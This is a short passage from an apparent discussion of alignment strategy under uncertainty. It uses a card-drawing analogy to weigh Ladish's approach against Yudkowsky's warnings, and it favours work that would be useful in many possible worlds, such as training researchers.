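One commenter thought Ladish's approach might avoid the inconsistency that comes from averaging log odds. It does if the player maximises her chance of winning, because she then weights each card by how likely she is to draw it and how much it would help. Yudkowsky's warnings are about people who get those estimates wrong, and changing the slogan doesn't improve the estimates. The warnings matter most to someone like the two-worlds respondent, because she may never get feedback on whether the world she is working for is the real one. They are also a reason to prefer work that would be useful in many worlds, such as training good researchers, over a scheme that depends on one guess about how alignment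 will turn out.
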